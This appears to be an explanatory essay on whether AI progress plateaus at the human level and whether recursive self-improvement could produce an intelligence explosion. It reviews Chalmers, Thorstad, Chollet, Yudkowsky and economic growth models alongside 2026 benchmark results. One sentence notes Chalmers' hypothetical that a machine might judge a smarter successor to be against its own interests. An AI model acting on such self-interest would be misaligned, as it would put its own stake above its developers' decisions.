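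*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) rejected one version of this argument. Its author, Katja Grace, is a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She agreed that the brains of the slowest and cleverest people are nearly identical, but denied that we can infer from this how hard it is to get a machine from one level to the other. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could fix one of those in an afternoon, because the design work is already done. Someone building their first car from scratch might need two centuries to get from the speed of a broken rocket car to that of a working one.

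People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If they cause much of the variation in intelligence, ability would vary widely no matter how easy or hard it was to design a better brain. Grace added that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, but when AI passed the level of the dead long ago, this was no sign that it would soon pass the living.

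Her argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence that human performance varies widely. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Such gaps may be due as much to training as to intelligence, and AI Impacts concludes that we can learn little about the pace of AI from human variation alone.

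The history of AI is better evidence. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion. The table gives later estimates from AI Impacts (2020) and its pages on individual games.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
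| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Progress within these periods could be very uneven. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a many-time world champion in about six months.

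Grace also gave reasons why a more general AI might cross the range faster. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. She estimated very roughly, from the weak link between brain size and intelligence, that people would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size. Going from beginner to champion takes about 2,000 points, which would be about seven doublings at that rate but 33 to 67 at the chess programs' rate. A reader of her post pointed out that beginners and champions differ hugely in practice as well as in talent. Crossing times in chess may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI would take to cross the range of general intelligence.

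Language models have crossed the range of human ability in mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. In 2021 they often failed at word problems for schoolchildren, and by late 2026 they were solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Grace's figure of decades therefore looks too long as a general rule, though the crossing still took years.

### What happened after machines passed people?

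If the human level were a barrier, game programs should have improved more slowly once they reached it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) provides ratings to test this. In 1957 the best program had an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. By July 2020 the best program was at 3,558, compared with a human record of 2,882. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead gives the program odds of about 49 to one.

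By these ratings, chess programs gained about 43 points a year until they matched the best human player, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The exact figures are unreliable, because the early ratings are rough and the later ones come mostly from games between programs, but they show no sign of a slowdown at the human level. In Go, the 89 wins out of 100 correspond to a gain of about 360 points in the five months after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player.

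Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so programs that play them never needed a human judge. The history of these programs shows that people are not near the limit in these games and that machines don't slow down because they have reached our level, but it can't show the same for work that only people can grade.

### How did AI compare with people in 2026?

In mathematics, the best systems have passed nearly everyone. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks researching one. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, once warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored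 97.6 per cent. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and the professor who wrote it said the model's solution was quite close to his own.

The proofs of late 2026 went further, because nobody knew the answers in advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had seen only a 10 per cent chance of AI or anyone else solving another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. But people may not have been far behind on this problem. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

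Famous successes can mislead us about what AI can usually do, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and not the ones they fail on. They also often leave out how much computing they used and how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to correct for this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the others solved none. This score is low but not below the human level, since no person had solved any of the 68. It shows that AI can't yet solve such problems cheaply and on demand.

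Comparisons with people also depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and human testers can solve nearly all of them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than people on 96 per cent of the levels. Its score fell to 62.7 per cent with the standard software. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard software deletes the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's setup let it keep its notes. The lower score is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the higher one is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember what they have just tried.

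The same model scores lower on office work. Business Standard reports 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that involves automating a series of steps. Without human scores on the same tests, we can't tell how far the model is from matching an office worker. But the results fit the worry that progress is slower on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

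### One line or many?

These results make it hard to treat the human level as a single threshold. Machines passed the best chess players in 2006 and the best Go players in 2017. In 2026 they passed nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, but their scores on office tasks do not show that they did the same there. The ranking of AI models also varies by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined mathematics score but came behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

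*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual picture, in which AI starts out narrow and subhuman, becomes general at about the human level and then becomes superintelligent. In that picture, a system that excels at a few tasks is still subhuman. A system that excels at research mathematics but often fails at routine office tasks does not fit this picture well.

The human level also changes. The best human chess players now learn from programs, so the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them. Each skill also has at least two human levels, the average person's and the best expert's, and AI may pass them years apart.

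A general plateau at the human level is very unlikely, since machines have already passed that level in several fields without slowing down. However, AI could far surpass people wherever a computer can check the answer and stay near the level of its human judges elsewhere. Such an AI would not count as superintelligent, because it would be far ahead in only some intellectual tasks. It could still be extremely powerful, particularly if it surpassed people at designing better AI.

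## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one possible?

If machines become better than people at designing AI, they could build even better machines, which could do the same. Good was sure in 1965 that this would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers worked out what has to be true for each machine in the series to lead to the next.

### From the first superhuman machine to superintelligence

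Chalmers calls the first machine more intelligent than any person AI₁, and whoever built it AI₀. He writes δ for the gap in intelligence between them, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if the gap is at least that big. AI₂ is then a machine that AI₁ builds and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ is one that AI₂ builds, and so on. His argument has three premises:

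1. If there is a machine more intelligent than any person, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If the series never ends, it will reach superintelligence.

The first premise is true by definition. The third could fail if the gains never added up to superintelligence. Chalmers avoids this by defining δ as a ratio, such as 10 per cent, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Enough gains of 10 per cent will then always reach that multiple.

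The second premise depends on the proportionality thesis. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale, and the best machine they can build scores 110. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so by the thesis it can build one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they can build, which means a score of at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. That machine can build one that scores 133, and at this rate a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If each gain were only 1 per cent, it would take 463.

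If the thesis is false, the series can end at once. If the machine that scores 110 is no better at designing AI than the people who built it, it can build another machine that scores 110 but nothing better.

Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. It has to hold for only one kind of mind that engineers can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

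### When the gains shrink

In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this series with two others, all starting from a human level of 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
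| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

When each gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the start. In the last column, the gains shrink more slowly and intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. Diminishing returns can therefore rule out superintelligence in practice even when they set no upper limit on intelligence.

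In all three columns, though, machines pass the human level in the first generation and stay above it. If the proportionality thesis is false, machines may never get far beyond that level, but they could still pass it.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He expects that a 10 per cent gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain even larger. His example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

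The philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections to this example. First, it is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high later. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. If we judge Turing's design ability by its results, it was far above average, so the example doesn't show a small difference having a large effect.

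A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument. A "superteacher" would teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the proportionality thesis is false for teaching, because the capacity of pupils' brains would eventually limit the gains. Engineers are better placed because they can change the machine itself as well as what it learns. But the parody shows that an activity can improve the people who do it without producing ever larger improvements.

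### What else could go wrong

Chalmers argues that self-amplification, correlation and manifestation together produce a singularity, his word for an intelligence explosion. Any of the three can fail, so he identifies three classes of obstacle.

Structural obstacles are built-in limits that prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. He considers the last of these, diminishing returns, the most serious. Because structural obstacles are built in, they would count against the claim that intelligence will keep growing past the human level unless something stops it.

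Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively has little to do with the abilities people care about. A machine might become a brilliant programmer and remain a poor diplomat. Chalmers replies that such a machine could perhaps write a separate program that was good at diplomacy. This helps only if the machine can tell which of its programs are better at diplomacy, and judging that would depend on the same slow and unreliable feedback that people get.

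Chalmers also considers manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, which leave the ability to create a more intelligent machine intact but prevent its use. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, though he expects energy to last for many generations of machines. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, which could affect machines as well as people. Designers might build a machine that has no inclination to create a successor, or the machine might work out that a more intelligent successor would be against its interests.

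Chalmers accepts that a single machine with a strong wish to build better machines would be enough to keep intelligence growing, if it is the first to surpass people. If other machines that surpass people already exist, they may be able to block it.

### Prinz, McDermott and the missing debate

Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries, many of them about other parts of the argument. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objected that the argument proves both too much and too little. He reasoned that if it worked, superintelligence would probably exist already, because superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most creatures like us would live in one. He thought our creators would then probably destroy us before we could build something that threatened them.

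Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as when scientists leave a program running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. A superintelligence built inside such a simulation would pose little danger to whoever was running it. In any case, destruction by our creators would be a defeater, and Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will arise if there are no defeaters. Prinz's argument about simulations therefore doesn't count against the proportionality thesis.

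The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of gains will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must be more intelligent than the last by at least δ. This is logically correct, but a definition can't ensure that anyone can build the next machine. McDermott also doubted that any method of improving AI could be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a method only has to get a little way past the human level, because more intelligent machines would think of better methods.

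Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, and wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it. He also offered a fallback argument that even if machines could be only slightly more intelligent than people, they could be much faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so the example is extreme. Experiments would also still take time.

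### Can the growth stay fast?

The most detailed criticism of the thesis came later, in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it rises that much in under 18 months.

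Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary it is depends on what one compares it with. A comment on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, cites research suggesting that the world economy's growth rate has itself risen over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. But such patterns can end. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model of accelerating population growth that predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion. His demand for strong evidence is fair when the claim is about an explosion, but it has less force against the claim that machines can pass people, since they have already done so in several fields.

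Next, he argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules may explain part of this fall. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

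Computer chips show the same pattern. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom assumed that the effort stayed roughly constant, and inferred that progress becomes easier as machines become more capable. Thorstad is right that the history of chips suggests progress becomes harder.

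But progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), this happens when the amount of research grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes two years, and each further doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last. If AI does the research and works twice as fast after each doubling, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 13.5. If each doubling instead required three times as much work as the last, the second would take three years and the third four and a half.

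For chips, research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machines did that research, and each doubling made them more than 14 per cent more productive at it, progress would speed up. Nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at a similar rate. Thorstad's evidence therefore suggests that acceleration is harder to achieve, but doesn't rule it out.

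Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments to finish. Such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress but not how far it can go. A tenfold speed-up would also fit ten years of research into one, which most people would consider a kind of explosion.

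Bottlenecks do more damage when they use up part of each gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a pipeline in which developers must generate, evaluate, train and deploy each new system, and part of any improvement may be lost along the way. If half of each gain were lost, a first gain of 10 per cent would lead to gains of 5 and then 2.5 per cent, as in Chalmers's example. Human review could cause such losses, because people may not be able to check the work as fast as machines produce it.

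Physical limits are the fourth reason. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and densely packed circuits overheat. All growth in a finite world must eventually meet such limits, but we can infer little from this about where machine intelligence will level off. Computing power can also keep growing even if transistors shrink more slowly, since companies can buy more chips and design them specifically for AI.

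Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

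Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, since a linear gain in chess ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has since grown exponentially. But this only partly answers him, because companies also exponentially increased the computing power behind their models. He could still say that the growth came from ever larger inputs and that more intelligent models contributed little to it.

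Thorstad's five reasons count against growth that is both fast and long-lasting. He is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond what we know. A reader could accept all five reasons and still expect machines to pass the best human experts in most fields, perhaps over several decades.

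In the forum discussion, one reader asked why growth would have to be sustained, since people might lose control after only a few days of explosive growth. The reply was that a short burst would produce something like the growth of population since 1800, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. The effect of a burst depends largely on where it starts and how far it goes. A tenfold gain matters far more if it starts near the human level than at the level of a mouse.

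### Is intelligence in the brain or in the civilisation?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so that nobody can raise it very far by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the research group that Yudkowsky founded.)

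Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern. Across all possible sequences of heads and tails, no method predicts the next toss better than guessing. But if a real coin has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a method that learns from the past will expect about two-thirds of future tosses to be heads, and will usually be close. The real world has many such regularities, and human intelligence is general enough to work even on the Moon.

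Later events support Yudkowsky's view on this point. In 2017 Chollet could fairly describe AI as extremely specialised, but a single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. Chollet has also changed his assessment of AI. He designed ARC-AGI-1, an early set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that systems that fail the test have almost no ability to adapt and that those that pass have at least some.

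Chollet also argued that a better brain isn't enough, because people with exceptionally high IQs don't, in his view, solve major outstanding problems. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all have nearly the same design, so differences among people can't show what a different design could do. The same reasoning would imply that humans can't reach the Moon because even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

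His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed all the skill people had built up in the game. Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact. But in 2026 AI systems also solved several major open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's prediction that a superhuman mind would achieve little more than a clever person.

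Chollet's best argument is that no individual person can build a machine more intelligent than a human. It takes thousands of researchers working together, using books, computers and mathematics that earlier generations left them. In Chalmers's terms, AI₀ is a whole civilisation. If so, a machine slightly more intelligent than one person could not build its successor alone, just as one person could not, and the series would not start.

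Yudkowsky replied that a machine could outdo a civilisation at a particular task, as Deep Blue did at chess. Large groups also combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. And with enough chips, a single machine that was good at AI research could be copied to form a whole research community.

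This last point answers much of Chollet's objection, but it makes the chips as important as the intelligence. Events so far partly support both sides. Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, but it drew on a result from another company's AI and on centuries of human mathematics.

### Does progress come at a steady pace?

In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He thinks science already works like this. Better tools help scientists make better tools, yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He expected AI to improve at a roughly linear pace too.

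Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, which shows that people often find ways around bottlenecks. That growth refutes the general claim that real systems can't grow exponentially, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, since part of the growth came from having more workers. He largely agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, but blamed badly run institutions.

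To test whether human brains are a bottleneck in AI research, he imagined researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have only ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. If the computers were a thousand times as fast instead, and the researchers were ordinary, he guessed that progress would be at most five times as fast. Both guesses allow for large losses to bottlenecks and still imply much faster progress.

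In 2026, AI settled several famous mathematical problems within months, which is evidence against a linear pace in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, where researchers have to wait for experiments. It also doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own improvement, because a machine can be very good at proving theorems without being equally good at designing AI.

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this alone doesn't show that the improvements sustain themselves. *From Grind to Grasp* suggests a stricter test. Across a whole series of systems, each one must help build the next, which must then need less effort for a similar gain or get a bigger gain from the same resources.

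*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that progress is self-sustaining only if AI can speed it up without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. This is hard to check because AI companies have been buying many more chips while having AI do more of their research, and faster progress could come from either. A clean test would keep the number of chips and staff fixed over several generations of models, but competing companies have little reason to run one.

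## How fast could self-improving AI grow, and where would it level off?

Even if AI helps to build better AI, progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down. The outcome depends on how much faster research goes each time the AI doing it improves. Researchers often model this with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and A^r means A raised to the power r. Each time capability doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^r. It doubles if r is 1, rises by 41 per cent if r is 0.5, and quadruples if r is 2.

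Under the equation, capability takes (A^(1−r) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − r)) years to climb from 1 to any level A, or ln A ÷ k years when r is exactly 1. The table sets k at 0.35 a year, so capability starts out growing at 35 per cent a year in every row.

| r | Shape of growth | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 141 | 1.4 million | never |
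| 0 | Straight line | 26 | 2,854 | never |
| 0.5 | Between a straight line and an exponential | 12 | 175 | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.6 | 20 | never |
| 1.5 | Singular | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

In the last row, capability would become infinite about nine weeks after the thousandfold mark. Some real data has followed this kind of growth for long periods. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that for most of history, the percentage growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to the population's size, which corresponds to an r of 2. That pattern ended in the 20th century.

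No value of r produces a plateau. When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but capability still eventually passes every level. A ceiling has to come from something this equation leaves out.

### Where r comes from

Many recent models of self-improving AI borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain why ever more researchers were producing only steady growth. His equation is

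dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent, unless more researchers join.

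Growth is therefore slower than exponential when the number of people is fixed. Jones attributes the exponential growth of real economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI could make the number of researchers depend on the technology itself. Suppose that AI does all the research, that C is the available computing power, and that A is now the efficiency with which software uses it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

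dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as before with

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers more than make up for the added difficulty of the work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Swapping the two values lowers r to 0.8, and each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

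Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, more than of intelligence, because the company gets more and more copies of the same researcher. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model also depends on enough copies being able to do any research task, which may not be true.

### How hard is AI research getting?

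The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their data on computer chips include the 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. When both research and technology grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that

λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

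The 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so λ ÷ β was about 5. Economists call this ratio the return to research. If it's above 1, AIs doing research with fixed computing power would make progress accelerate.

Chips easily pass the test by this measure. But chip designers can't benefit from a better chip until someone builds the factory to make it, which takes years.

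Software is quicker to change, but its returns seem to be lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates from several groups. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues used chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at vision and language models.

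| Estimate | Field | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The evidence so far leans towards acceleration but doesn't rule out a slowdown.

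In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Houlden and two other economists treat AI as one sector of an economy in which progress in each sector can help the others. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which could then run more AI researchers. In principle, a loop too weak to accelerate by itself could be part of a larger loop that does. The larger loop would probably be slower, because it includes factories.

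### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to measuring all research ability on one scale. If a researcher's ability is just a quantity of labour, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and also doubts that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

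His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. He shows that with fixed computing power and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. The last symbol, σ (sigma), lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is again λ > β.

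If AI's capabilities don't improve enough, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, even unlimited computing power can raise output to at most 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone. When AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, that limit is ten times if σ is 0, and about 370 times at Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61.

But if efficiency doesn't improve enough, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks as AI becomes able to do them. The number of AI researchers stays the same while their work gets harder.

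Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by comparing two growth rates. He estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these figures, or 1.07, which is barely enough to meet the condition. For capability, he uses the growth of METR's time horizon, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. After he removes the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, the return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

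All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

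Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. One source implies that software efficiency grows about 9 per cent each year, and another implies that it more than triples. An explosion never occurred in the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli may have overestimated the return to labour, because he counts only staff as the input to past research. Companies' computing power also grew quickly in those years, and larger experiments may have produced some of the gains. Correcting even a 7 per cent overestimate would bring the return down to the threshold. On the other hand, AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do could speed up research more than he allows, since he counts this ability only as a gain in efficiency.

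### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The logarithm of A rises slowly as A grows, but it has no upper limit, so neither does the percentage growth rate. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes two years. Under this equation, the next doublings take very roughly one-half, one-third and one-quarter as long as the first, and so on. The first ten doublings take about 6 years, the first hundred about 10 years and the first thousand about 15 years. The total time has no upper limit, so capability is finite at every date. In Solomonoff's model, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total never exceeds four years.

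For any rule dA/dt = f(A) in which progress never stops, the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Each small gain dA takes time dA ÷ f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If the total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time.

A log A growth could happen if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that twice as many researchers did slightly more than twice as much work. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it would be little more than a curiosity if progress were perfectly smooth, because growth would fall below it if ideas got even slightly harder to find, but real AI progress comes in steps.

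### How long does each round take?

When someone puts a microphone near a loudspeaker, the sound builds up in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone before each increase. At 30 metres, each step takes about a tenth of a second. In AI development, a step may consist of designing, training and testing a new model, which can take months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

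If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. Ord proves that growth in steps becomes infinite in finite time only when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

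Suppose capability doubles each round, and the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The table shows what happens if rounds keep getting shorter, and what happens if none can take less than a month.

| Round | Capability afterwards | Ends in month (no minimum) | Ends in month (one-month minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
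| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 23.63 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 23.99998 | 38.5 |

If the doubling time has no minimum, capability becomes infinite at 24 months. If the minimum is one month, growth becomes exponential, with capability doubling every month, or increasing about 4,100-fold a year. The two cases are identical for the first 22.5 months.

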